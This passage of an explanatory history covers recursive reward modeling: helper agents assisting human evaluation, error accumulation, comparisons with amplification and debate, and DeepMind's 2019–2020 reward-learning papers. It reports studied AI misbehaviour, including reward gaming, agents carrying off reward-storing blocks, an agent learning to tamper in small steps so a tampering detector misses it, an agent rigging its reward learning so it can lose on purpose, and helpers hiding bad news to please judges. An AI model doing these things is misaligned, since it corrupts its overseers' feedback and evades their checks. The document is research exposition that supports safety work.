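A helper agent assists a person in evaluating another agent's work. Recursive reward modeling produces a series of agents, $A_1$, $A_2$, $A_3$ and so on, in which each agent is the helper for the next:

1. The person trains $A_1$ by ordinary reward modeling, on a task simple enough to judge without help.
2. The person trains $A_2$ on a harder task. $A_1$ examines $A_2$'s work and reports to the person, who then judges the work. These judgments train $A_2$ by reward modeling, as before.
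3. The person repeats step 2 with the next agent. At stage $k$, $A_{k-1}$ helps the person judge $A_k$.

The helper's task differs from the main agent's. If $A_2$ writes programs, $A_1$ might run them on test cases or explain in plain words what a function does. Leike and colleagues also suggest that a helper could summarize large amounts of data, interpret what happens inside the main agent's network, or solve a small problem that the person has separated from the evaluation.

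The person divides only the evaluation into parts. $A_2$ does its whole task and can use any method that earns reward, so nobody has to know how to break programming into steps.

The recursion can continue only if each helper's task is simpler and narrower than that of the agent it helps judge. It relies on Assumption 2, that evaluating outcomes is often easier than producing the right behavior.

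The researchers expected joint training to make more sense in practice than training the agents one after another, although the sequential version is the clearest to describe. A helper trained only on the poor programs of a half-trained $A_2$ may be useless on the better ones that come later, much as the frozen reward models in the Atari experiments failed on play that was missing from their training data. The agents may also share parameters or be copies of a single network.

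As $k$ grows, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation and judges at a coarser level. People are meant to hand over the details once they trust the helpers to handle them competently. If a person trusts a helper too early, no later step is guaranteed to reveal the mistake.

### Judging a chip design

In the 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, Leike explained the method using the example of an agent that designs computer chips. The agent produces a huge schematic, too complicated for even an expert chip designer to understand. But the expert knows what matters in a chip, such as how many calculations it can do per second and how hot it gets.

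The expert plans the evaluation from the top down, assigning a helper to each aspect of the chip. One helper writes a report on the chip's thermal properties, and another works out how the chip would do on a standard speed test. The thermal report may itself be too complicated to judge directly, so the expert again asks what would make it a good report, and the answers define smaller tasks. The expert continues until every branch ends in a leaf task, which is one that a person can judge directly.

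Leike did not describe the lower levels, but one task at the lowest level could be to find how much power a single block of the chip draws and cite where the design files give the figure. An engineer can check that answer by opening the file.

Training then runs from the leaves up:

1. People train the leaf helpers by ordinary reward modeling. They compare two answers about a block's power and pick the better one, just as the judges in 2017 picked the better backflip.
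2. People train the thermal helper. When they compare two thermal reports, they have the leaf helpers' findings in front of them and can mark down a report that contradicts them. They train the speed helper in the same way.
3. People train the chip designer. For each pair of designs, they read the thermal and speed reports, decide how much heat is acceptable for how much speed, and say which design is better.
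4. A single reward model learns to predict these verdicts, and the chip designer trains to score well on it.

The fourth step is necessary because the chip designer will produce far more designs than anyone could put through the whole procedure. In Atari, the reward model predicted which clip a person would prefer. Here it has to predict which design a person would prefer after reading reports by helpers. The training of those helpers depended on other people's judgments of other helpers' work, and so on down to the leaves of the tree. Leike described this as distilling the whole tree of helpers and people into one model.

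Distillation makes the scheme practical, but it also brings back the weakness of ordinary reward modeling. The reward model has to predict from the schematic what the tree found through careful investigation. Where the prediction is wrong, the chip designer can exploit the error, like the agent in Hero that turned away from the spider. So the tree has to keep judging new designs throughout training, and each judgment takes much more work than glancing at a clip of one or two seconds.

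Some later papers use the name "recursive reward modeling" for a different method. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) describes successively more capable reward models that help train increasingly powerful systems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed et al., 2026) describes a hierarchy in which a higher-level model supervises each reward model. The original proposal has a reward model at every level, which may explain the confusion, but those reward models don't supervise one another. A reward model produces only a score, which gives a person nothing to read or check. The helpers are agents that produce reports, summaries and test results, which a person uses to reach a verdict at every level of the tree. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) correctly describes a sequence of agents that helps the user evaluate the next agent. In a chain of reward models, people would be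 present only at one end and would have no regular chance to notice an error further along.

The method also requires breaking evaluation down into parts that people can judge directly. Leike thought it would probably not suit tasks where this is impossible, and gave moral philosophy as a likely example. People could judge whether a book on ethics is novel, interesting and intuitively plausible. But real progress in ethics might require readers to change their values in the right direction, and Leike didn't know how anyone would evaluate that.

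### Novels, research papers and companies

In the first of the 2018 proposal's two shorter examples, an agent writes a fantasy novel. Reading whole novels to compare them would take a person days, so a helper summarizes the plot, checks the spelling and grammar, traces how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. Leike and colleagues point out that each task is simpler than writing a novel and that most educated people could do it. The example shows how helpers save time, but it is less clear that they preserve human judgment. A novel can have a sound plot and clean prose and still be dull, and a reader who has seen only the summary may not notice.

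In the second example, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and a helper reviews whether the experiments were sound, the writing is clear and the result is new. Academic peer review already works this way, though the NeurIPS experiment showed that it is unreliable. A helper agent could also rerun the experiments, which human reviewers rarely have time to do.

The researchers also compare the scheme to a company in which managers evaluate only the people who report to them, with help from other teams, and raise or lower their salaries accordingly. The user takes part at every level, from showing junior employees how to do their jobs to giving the chief executive instructions. If everyone is competent, the company can do work that no individual could do or even evaluate. But employees learn to please the manager who sets their salary, sometimes by hiding bad news. A helper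 trained on people's approval of its reports has the same incentive. At the lowest level, people can catch a false report by checking it themselves, but higher up they have to rely on other helpers.

### Plans and their worst flaws

Leike and colleagues use an analogy from logic to explain how much a person could judge with such help. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had introduced the analogy six months earlier for debate, a training scheme in which two models argue and a person picks the winner.

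In ordinary reward modeling, an agent proposes some behavior $x$, and the person accepts or rejects it. A logician would write the agent's task as

$$\exists x.\ \varphi(x)$$

which reads "there is an $x$ such that $\varphi(x)$", where $\varphi(x)$ means that the person accepts $x$. With a helper, the task becomes

$$\exists x\, \forall y.\ \varphi(x, y)$$

or "there is an $x$ such that for all $y$, $\varphi(x, y)$". Here $x$ is a plan that the main agent $A_2$ proposes, $y$ is a flaw that the helper $A_1$ points out, and $\varphi(x, y)$ means that the plan is still acceptable once the person has considered that flaw. A good plan has to survive every possible $y$.

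Suppose a plan for a factory could go wrong in 1,000 ways. An unaided human judge would have to think of all of them. If the helper always finds the worst flaw, the judge only has to consider that one, because if it is acceptable, so are the other 999. The judge's verdict on the plan trains $A_2$, and their verdict on whether the flaw is real and serious trains $A_1$.

Each further agent adds another alternation. With three, the formula reads "there is a plan such that for every flaw there is a good answer". Leike and colleagues note that mathematicians can write basically every formal statement they care about with finitely many alternations, which they think suggests that recursive reward modeling could cover a very general space of tasks. That conclusion needs more support, because writing a statement in this form doesn't settle whether it is true, and no algorithm can settle every such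 statement even about whole numbers. The formula also takes $\varphi$ as given, but for a factory or a novel, $\varphi$ is a person's opinion, which may be wrong or may change.

An anonymous reader commenting on Vika's post announcing the proposal objected that breaking a task into parts has nothing to do with "for all". An agent computing 1 + 2 + 3 + 4, for example, can divide the problem into 1 + 2, 3 + 4 and the sum of the two results, and the reader saw no $y$ there that ranges over every possibility.

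Leike replied that the reader was describing another method, the imitation of expert reasoning. In recursive reward modeling, the main agent proposes a plan instead of dividing its task. The helper suggests what the plan's largest weakness is, and the person decides whether that weakness is real and how serious it is. If verdicts are yes or no, the main agent wins when the plan passes and the helper wins when it fails, so the helper has a strong incentive to search through all the possible flaws. Leike added that real verdicts need not be yes or no, and the reader was satisfied with his reply.

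The reply answers the objection for a helper that searches for flaws, but most of the helpers in the researchers' examples do something else. A helper that summarizes a novel's plot isn't looking for flaws in the novel, so "for all" describes it only loosely, and nothing in its training pushes it to report the one fact that would change the verdict. People could reward the thermal helper either for describing the chip completely or for finding the spot that will overheat. The logic analogy supports the second way of training it more than the first.

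Finding the action that maximizes an arbitrary reward function is as hard as the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If the reward function can itself use something that solves NP problems instantly, the task moves up to a harder class, and each further level moves it up again. Christiano, who was then at OpenAI, cautioned that this is only a loose analogy for the scheme, because no agent in it actually finds the optimum.

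In the factory example, a trained helper finds a bad flaw, not necessarily the worst one, and a plan that passes may still have flaws the helper missed. Suppose the helper misses one serious flaw in ten. The main agent is rewarded when its plans pass, so training will favor plans whose flaws the helper misses. The helper could then miss far more than 10% of the serious flaws in the plans the agent finally produces. Irving and colleagues say that their arguments from complexity theory are only analogies. They take these arguments to show that, in theory, the models' abilities, rather than the judge's, could limit what people can supervise.

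### The argument by induction

A proof by induction shows that a statement holds for every natural number. It proves the statement for 1, and then proves that if the statement holds for any number, it also holds for the next. Leike and colleagues suggest that people could argue in the same way that a whole series of agents is aligned:

- **First agent.** $A_1$ behaves as the user intends, because the user can judge its work without help and reward modeling succeeds on such tasks.
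- **Next agent.** If $A_{k-1}$ behaves as the user intends, then with its help the user can judge $A_k$ accurately, so reward modeling makes $A_k$ behave as the user intends too.

The argument for recursive reward modeling has two stated conditions, that reward modeling produces aligned agents and that errors don't build up without limit. The step from one agent to the next also assumes that well-intentioned help is enough. A helper may do exactly what the user wants and still miss a flaw it isn't capable enough to find.

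The argument has a gap wherever the helpers together fail to cover the whole task. The researchers say that the evaluation has to be divided exhaustively, because the new agent might push any unassessed aspect in an arbitrary direction. Suppose the helpers for the chip report on its speed, heat and manufacturing cost, but nobody asks how long it will last. If thinner wires make the chip cheaper, training will push the agent to make them as thin as it can, even if they wear out sooner. The agent may sacrifice more durability as it gets better at optimizing the aspects that people check.

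Separate checks can also miss how the aspects combine. If the speed helper tests the chip at full power and the thermal helper measures its temperature at low power, both reports can be accurate and favorable even though the chip overheats whenever it runs fast.

Leike and colleagues have two remedies for gaps in the evaluation. The first uses agents to find them. $A_2$ proposes a way to divide the evaluation, and $A_1$ names aspects that the proposal leaves out. A person then has to recognize that an aspect such as durability matters, which is much easier than thinking of it. But the person also has to recognize omissions to train the critic, so an aspect whose importance no one understands will still be left out. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike placed this idea in the very distant future and expected that, for a long time, human experts would divide the evaluation by hand,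 which could be enough for many tasks with a tree three to five levels deep.

The second remedy is to judge a division by its real-world results, which works well when they come quickly. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, gives city design as an example of a task with slow results, since many problems appear only after people have lived in the city for a long time.

### How errors could accumulate

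The other weak point is that every trained agent makes some mistakes, while induction in mathematics deals with statements that are exactly true. If the leaf helpers make small errors, the helpers above them train on slightly wrong verdicts and may make larger errors. Leike called this one of the two main questions about the method, along with how well reward modeling works without recursion. He said in 2019 that DeepMind hadn't yet done much work on how errors accumulate.

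A toy model, which doesn't come from any of the papers, makes the question more precise. Let $e(k)$ be the share of verdicts on agent $A_k$ that are wrong, and suppose that

$$e(k) = 0.05 + c \times e(k-1)$$

The 0.05 stands for mistakes that people and reward models would make even with perfect helpers, and $c$ measures how strongly a helper's errors affect the next level. The first agent has no helper, so $e(1)$ is 5%.

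| Agent | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| $A_2$ | 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| $A_3$ | 8.8% | 15% | 23.8% |
| $A_4$ | 9.4% | 20% | 40.6% |

With $c$ = 0.5, the error rate settles at 10%, however many agents the series contains. With $c$ = 1.5, the verdicts on the fourth agent are not much better than chance. Any value below 1 keeps the errors bounded, but the bound can be too high to be useful, as with $c$ = 0.9, where the error rate climbs toward 50%.

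The induction argument therefore needs $c$ to be well below 1, which is hard to predict. People can lower $c$ by noticing when two reports contradict each other. Leike and colleagues also suggest using several helpers for the same job and training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. These measures help most when the helpers make different mistakes, but the proposal allows helpers to be copies of one network, and copies will tend to make the same mistakes.

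Reinforcement learning pushes $c$ up because an agent in training moves toward behavior its judges overrate, whereas the toy model treats errors as random. A helper that is wrong about 5% of ordinary chips may be wrong about most of the chips the designer ends up producing.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reports the closest experiment of the time. It tested iterated amplification, a general scheme in which a person works with several copies of a model to solve problems that the model can't yet solve alone, a model learns to match the results, and the process repeats. The experiment used five kinds of puzzle, with a script in place of the person. In one puzzle, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the model has to work out where a given item ends up after up to 63 moves. The script splits the problem in half.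 To follow an item for 32 moves, it asks the model where the item is after 16, then where an item starting there would be after 16 more.

Accuracy fell slightly with each level up, because a right answer required several right answers from the level below. But the errors remained manageable, and on all five tasks the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked examples.

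These conditions were highly favorable. The script never divided a puzzle badly, and every answer was simply right or wrong. The model also learned by copying answers, so it had no reward to gain from finding its judge's mistakes. The experiment shows that errors can stay small over several levels, but it doesn't test the pressure from reinforcement learning that would raise $c$ in recursive reward modeling. OpenAI ran a more realistic test in 2021, when it trained GPT-3 to summarize books from summaries of their parts.

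### Amplification, expert reasoning and debate

Several research groups were working on similar schemes in 2018. In the comments on Vika's post, Christiano described iterated amplification as a framework with two procedures. Amplification makes an agent more capable, usually by dividing a problem and having the agent work on each piece. Distillation then trains an efficient new agent from that slower but stronger system. Developers alternate between the two, hoping that both preserve alignment. Leike and colleagues use the same inductive reasoning.

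Recursive reward modeling fits this description. A person with helpers is a stronger judge than a person alone, and reward modeling turns that judge's verdicts into a new agent. Leike and colleagues therefore call their method an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling where other versions use supervised learning or imitation. They compare it with two other schemes in particular:

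| Scheme | What people provide | What they or the agents divide | What the model trains to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modeling | Verdicts on outcomes, with the help of reports | The evaluation | Score well on predicted verdicts |
| Imitation of expert reasoning | Examples of how to divide a question and combine the answers | The task | Give the answer that such reasoning leads to |
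| Debate | A verdict on who argued better | A disagreement, down to one decisive point | Win the argument |

The proposal illustrates the imitation of expert reasoning with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert would ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year, and how long the fruit stays in storage. If 6 million people each ate one pineapple a year, and each pineapple spent a week in storage, there would be about 115,000 in the country at any time. A model can learn to ask and answer these questions the way the expert would. Developers can then run many copies of it or train a new model to give the final answer directly.

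In this scheme, every step copies something an expert would do, so people can follow the reasoning. Leike and colleagues accept that it aims for more interpretable and trustworthy agents than recursive reward modeling does. But it also ties the agent to the quality of the expert's reasoning. In recursive reward modeling, people can comment on how an agent reached its result but don't have to, so a person can reward a good chip without knowing how to design one.

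*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) imagines recursive reward modeling as an unlimited tree of people and models, and compares it with the tree that results from imitation. The tree for recursive reward modeling can contain ideas that no human would ever produce. It can also include long-term strategies, which would not arise if each agent sought approval only for its next action. The overview counts both as potential performance advantages and potential safety risks.

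In debate, by contrast, two agents answer the same question and then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A person decides which agent said the most true and useful things, and that agent wins while the other loses. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every feature of the two places, because the disagreement is now only about how long a passport takes.

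The central claim behind debate is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, both agents do best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues tested this claim only in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits and left further testing to later work.

A helper that looks for the worst flaw in a plan is close to one side of a debate. The main difference is who decides what to examine. In the chip example, an expert lists the aspects in advance, and if durability is not on the list, no helper examines it. In a debate, the opponent can win by raising durability even if nobody thought of it beforehand. Debate therefore offers a way to catch omissions, which recursive reward modeling lacks when its helpers only write reports.

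A debate follows a single line of argument, but many choices depend on adding up many small considerations. Irving and colleagues suggest that one agent could summarize all the evidence while the other challenges any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but may not work otherwise. By contrast, a person with a set of reports from helper agents can weigh heat against speed directly.

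Leike and colleagues asked whether people can accurately judge a debate between agents that are better than them at persuasion and deception. The same question applies to their own method, because people also have to judge the helpers' reports. In a debate, each agent gains by exposing the other's misleading statements, but recursive reward modeling has this protection only if its designers include a helper to expose misleading reports.

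Christiano wrote that he and Irving considered debate and iterated amplification nearly equivalent, in that probably either both would work or neither would. On that view, the choice among these schemes matters less than whether people can judge hard problems by judging smaller pieces of them. All the schemes depend on that, and in 2018 none of the groups had shown that people could do it for a realistic task.

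### Wei Dai's question about novelty

Besides questioning whether users' judgment is reliable, Wei Dai asked under the same post whether the proposal contained anything new. Christiano had already described applying reward modeling recursively as a possible version of amplification, but DeepMind had announced its paper as a new research agenda. Dai was glad that more people would work on Christiano's ideas, but disappointed that DeepMind probably wouldn't produce a more promising approach, or at least one that might succeed if Christiano's failed.

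Leike answered, "I'm not entirely sure." When the DeepMind group developed its ideas, it had understood amplification to mean imitating expert reasoning. Leike later came to see amplification as a very broad framework for training systems with a person involved. On that reading, debate, recursive reward modeling and even AlphaGo all counted as amplification, and it wasn't obvious to Leike what would not.

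Another commenter pointed out that the announcement linked to Christiano's work. Dai replied that this was not the issue. Christiano's earlier post had described the same recursion, Dai said, so either Dai was missing something or the DeepMind group hadn't read the post.

Christiano agreed that recursive reward modeling fits the framework of iterated amplification, but understood that the group had arrived at it "mostly independently". He had meant the framework mainly as a tool for analysis, not as a claim to priority, and hoped he had not made it harder for others to get credit for ideas that happened to fit it. He thought training methods would quite likely take this form even if nobody read his work, because it is a natural way to use current machine learning. He also corrected Leike, saying that debate does not, on the face of it, fit the framework.

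Dai was right about priority, and neither Leike nor Christiano disputed it. A month before the DeepMind paper, Christiano and colleagues had written that for many important applications they expected to learn a reward function from the amplified system and train a model to maximize it. The DeepMind paper developed the idea for reward modeling in particular and listed ways it could fail, with possible remedies for each. In the 2019 interview, Leike said that much of the discussion at OpenAI and at Ought, a research organization working on similar problems, centered on question-answering systems and language models, whereas DeepMind wanted to train agents that watch videos, use computers and take long sequences of actions in the world.

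## What DeepMind built and did not build, 2019–2020

In December 2019, thirteen months after the proposal, Leike said that recursive reward modeling was still "only in the idea stage". He was then leading DeepMind's agent alignment team, which was trying to scale up reward modeling. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he described the team as one of three subteams working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AI that could do most of what people can do. Another studied the incentives agents have in different situations. The third tried to find out how DeepMind's best agents make decisions by watching their behavior and looking inside their neural networks.

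In 2019 and 2020, DeepMind's researchers produced a series of papers on one-step reward learning, some with outside collaborators. On his homepage, Leike later summed up his work at DeepMind as prototyping reinforcement learning from human feedback, the name most people now use for reward modeling.

### Why the recursive step went untested

Leike said that a test task would need two properties that are hard to combine. It would have to be too hard for a person to judge directly, because otherwise the helpers would have nothing to add, yet easy enough for existing agents to learn. His example, designing a computer chip, had the first property but was far too hard for the agents of 2019 to learn.

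The tasks his team was working on had only the second. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018), Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues had trained agents to follow instructions about arranging blocks in a simple grid world. Their reward model learned from expert examples what each instruction required, and could then reward agents correctly for some instructions not in the examples. By late 2019 Leike's team was training agents to follow instructions in 3D environments, and he said that reward modeling had coped with every problem they had tried. But anyone can see whether an agent has put one block next to another. Leike expected recursion to become worth testing when the team ran out of tasks that people could judge unaided, or found a feasible task that required helpers.

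He did have one experiment in mind, which was to make chess artificially hard to judge. The researchers would pretend that no program could tell who had won, so a person would have to judge from the board whether it was checkmate. A professional could do this quickly, but an amateur who knows little more than the rules would struggle. Helper agents would color the squares under threat to help the amateur decide, and the amateur's verdicts would train the agent that plays chess.

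Leike gave several reasons for not running the experiment. Machines could already play chess, so the result wouldn't impress anyone or add a new ability. It would provide only one data point, and the researchers could treat coloring squares and playing chess as two separate reward modeling tasks, and they knew the second was solvable. The interesting part would be learning how to cope with wrong verdicts, and he thought researchers could study that in easier experiments without recursion.

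The last two reasons are weaker than they look. Suppose the helper sometimes colors a square as threatened when the king could safely move there. The amateur will then call checkmate too early, and the chess agent will earn reward for reaching those positions. The researchers would never find this problem by training the two agents separately or by adding random mistakes to the labels. Random mistakes had done little damage in most of the Atari games. With chess, the researchers could also have checked every verdict against the rules, as learned rewards had been checked against a hidden score in the Atari experiments.

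Leike's two main questions about the method were how well a single step works and how errors accumulate over several. He put the single step first because a tree of helpers can't work if its basic component doesn't. DeepMind's papers from these years are almost entirely about the first question.

His doubt about moral philosophy concerns a more lasting obstacle than the lack of a test task. He thought the field has few hard facts to check and that people's intuitions about it are difficult to teach in a way that generalizes. More capable agents would make harder experiments possible, but they wouldn't by themselves give ethics a set of agreed answers to train on.

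### Feedback on imagined behavior

In the Atari experiments, people judged only what the agent had done, so an agent trained that way has to take a harmful action before anyone can tell it not to. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed asking people about imagined behavior instead. Reddy, a Berkeley student, did the work during an internship at DeepMind, and Leike was a coauthor.

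Their method, ReQueST, starts by training a network to predict what happens next in the environment. This network serves as a simulator. The software then searches for imagined stretches of behavior that would be useful to ask about, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Those labels train the reward model, and the agent finally plans its actions using the simulator and the reward model together. The software looks for four kinds of behavior:

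- behavior on which several copies of the reward model disagree, because a label there is likely to change their predictions
- behavior with the highest predicted reward, because some of it will be reward hacking
- behavior with the lowest predicted reward, to confirm what counts as unsafe
- behavior unlike anything the user has labeled so far

For each kind, the software searches for the behavior $\tau$ that maximizes

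$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how well the behavior fits the description, $p(\tau)$ is its probability according to the simulator, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. With $\lambda$ at zero, the software can ask about situations that could hardly occur.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square while avoiding a trap near the opposite corner. It started near the goal during training and near the trap during testing. Agents that received feedback only on real behavior never learned about the trap, and 75% of their test runs failed. ReQueST's reward model recognized every unsafe position, and its agent never entered one. ReQueST also did better than the same alternatives in a car racing game.

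The navigation task favors the method, because the researchers designed it so that only unrealistic questions would reveal the trap. In the racing game, fully realistic questions worked best. The simulator also needs training data, which the researchers collected through random exploration, and such exploration can itself be dangerous. All the users were scripts that knew the true reward.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the scripts with people. All were at DeepMind except Leike, who had moved to OpenAI by the time the paper appeared. The agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena, and in one version it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours carefully exploring the arena to provide data for the simulator. One contractor then spent 10 hours watching clips generated by the simulator and drawing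 a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing from moment to moment.

The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. Training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and nearly all of those falls were the contractors' mistakes. But 94% of the human time went into showing the system how the arena works, and only 6% into showing it what people wanted. The curves also rewarded being close to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand beside one forever. To prevent this, the researchers added a handwritten bonus of 100 points for making a nearby apple disappear.

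This was close to the prototype Leike had hoped for in 2019, an agent that plans with a learned simulator and a reward model trained on human feedback. He had wanted to use it to study harder problems, such as agents interfering with their off switch or their reward.

### Agents that influence their own feedback

The 2018 proposal's main remedy for reward gaming was to keep collecting feedback while the agent trains. This creates a new risk, because the agent may be able to influence the reward function it is learning. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues worked out when this can happen. Armstrong was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and his three co-authors were at DeepMind.

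They use the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker is easier, so a child with that goal earns a reward of 10, while a child who wants to be a doctor earns 1. Whether the child can manipulate the outcome depends on what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Type of learning |
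|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |

In the riggable case, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask, so a child who wants high reward asks the mother. Learning is unriggable if nothing the agent does can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. Learning is uninfluenceable if the agent is only discovering a fact about the world, such as what both parents think. The case with independent parents doesn't meet this second condition because the parents will sometimes disagree, and then the child's choice of whom to ask determines the career.

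A second example shows that unriggable learning can still be unsafe. A coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is supposed to earn reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can reverse the rule so that it earns reward when the other side wins. It still has a 50% chance of ending up with each reward function, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule and then deliberately loses.

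Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with a riggable learning process may choose a course certain to earn less under every reward function it is considering, just to push its learning toward an easier one. They also give a general method for making a learning process uninfluenceable, but their definition of that term requires the facts about the world to determine which reward function is right, or at least how likely each one is. When a person's wishes are unsettled, someone has to decide which facts those are. This is close to the question Wei Dai had criticized the 2018 proposal for leaving out.

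### Blocks that store the reward

Ordinary simulators can't show whether an agent would tamper with its reward, because the reward reaches the agent through a channel that its actions can't affect. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, all at DeepMind, built a 3D environment without that protection, described in *REALab* (2020). Leike was not among them. The reward is the distance between two blocks on the floor, so the agent can change the reward it receives by pushing the blocks or carrying them away. The blocks stand in for any feedback process that an agent can disturb, including a person. For example, a digital assistant might get its user addicted to games because that makes the user easier to please.

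Much the same team used the environment to test a remedy in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). The agents' task was to collect apples, with small ones worth 1 point and a large one behind a locked door worth 10. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning tended to ignore the apples, go straight to the blocks and carry them off.

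The remedy has two parts. The first replaces rewards with approval, a score for how good an action is given all its later consequences. The agent then only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step, so it gains nothing by preparing to tamper later. But it will still grab a block if it is already next to one.

The second part, decoupling, deals with that. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks for approval of the other, $k$. The score it receives is

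$$\text{observed approval} = \delta(k) + c(a)$$

where $\delta(k)$ is the true approval of the action it asked about and $c(a)$ is the distortion caused by the action it took. Suppose that eating an apple deserves 5 and grabbing a block deserves 0, but grabbing a block adds 100 to the reading. If the agent always asks about the action it takes, grabbing reads 100 and eating reads 5, so it learns to grab. Now suppose that it asks about a separate action and grabs a block 10% of the time. The distortion averages 10 whatever it asks about, so eating reads 15 on average and grabbing reads 10. The true gap of 5 survives, and training favors the apple.

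The table gives the results for the apple task. The approval agents in it used policy gradients, a standard type of reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
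| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

An agent with a secure reward gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is probably a fair measure of accidents. Decoupled approval matched that rate. But most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval, which cut tampering from 78% to 18%, and decoupling accounted for the rest.

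The tampering detector was a separate network that ended the episode when it recognized tampering. It missed no cases when the researchers tested it on an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The frozen reward models in the Atari experiments had failed in the same way.

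Uesato and colleagues base their mathematical argument on the assumption that tampering shifts all scores equally, which they concede is too strong for many real settings. A manipulative assistant, for example, might persuade its user to approve of manipulation in particular. The researchers also assume that approval is accurate. In their experiments, it came from a network that had already learned the task with a secure reward.

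That second assumption gives up much of what made reward modeling attractive. Under the 2018 proposal, people would judge results, and the agent would work out which actions led to them. To approve an action, a person must know in advance where it will lead. The researchers suggest that amplification or debate could help people make such judgments, so this defense against tampering may need the kind of assistance that DeepMind had not yet built.

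### Measuring a reward model directly

Researchers usually test a reward model by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. If the agent does badly, the fault may lie in the reward model or in the training. The reward model may also be wrong even when the agent does well. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the model ranks A first and C above B. The agent will correctly choose A, so the error will stay hidden until A is unavailable.

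Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, found a way to compare two reward functions without training an agent. Gleave was at Berkeley and DeepMind, and the paper lists Leike at OpenAI but notes that he did part of the work at DeepMind. Their measure first removes differences that can't affect the best policy, such as a bonus for approaching the goal that the agent loses again if it backs away. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of rewards over a sample of possible steps, and converts it to a distance:

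$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for reward functions that agree perfectly and 1 for exact opposites.

In a simple maze, a reward function learned from comparisons was at a distance of about 0.07 from the true one. Agents trained on it scored −5.6, almost as good as the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. A reward function learned from demonstrations was 0.57 away, and agents trained on it scored −27.3. The ranking held when the researchers moved the wall of the maze.

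They also built a reward function to defeat their own measure. It matched the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. On a sample of steps from random behavior, which rarely reached the spot, the measured distance between the two functions was only 0.02, yet agents trained on this function scored −30.4. A sample that mixed random and expert behavior raised the distance to 0.40. So the measure can miss the kind of isolated error that agents are good at finding, unless the sample includes it. It also requires a true reward function for comparison, which usually doesn't exist outside test environments.

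### The challenges these papers addressed

The 2018 proposal had named five challenges for reward modeling. The papers match them unevenly:

| Challenge | Papers | What they contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | Reddy and colleagues; Rahtz and colleagues | More informative questions, and a count of the human hours needed |
| Feedback distribution | Reddy and colleagues; Gleave and colleagues | Labels for situations the agent has not visited, and a test of whether a reward model carries over to new ones |
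| Reward hacking: gaming | Reddy and colleagues | A search for exploits before the agent acts |
| Reward hacking: tampering | Armstrong and colleagues; Kumar and colleagues; Uesato and colleagues | Definitions, a test environment and a partial remedy |
| Unacceptable outcomes | Reddy and colleagues; Rahtz and colleagues | Learning about dangers in a simulator |
| Reward-result gap | Gleave and colleagues | A way to tell a bad reward model from bad training |

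The papers dealt most with tampering, although Leike and colleagues had thought gaming might be the greatest weakness of their approach. DeepMind did not try to close the reward-result gap in any of them, which includes the risk that an agent may learn a goal other than its reward. None of the papers used a helper agent, so they provide no evidence on how errors pass from one level of the recursion to the next.

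## Leike's move to OpenAI and the work already under way there

While Leike's team at DeepMind had no suitable task for testing recursion, researchers at OpenAI had extended reward modeling from games to language. By the autumn of 2020 they were also using weaker models to help people supervise stronger ones. Leike joined them in early 2021.

### A change of managers

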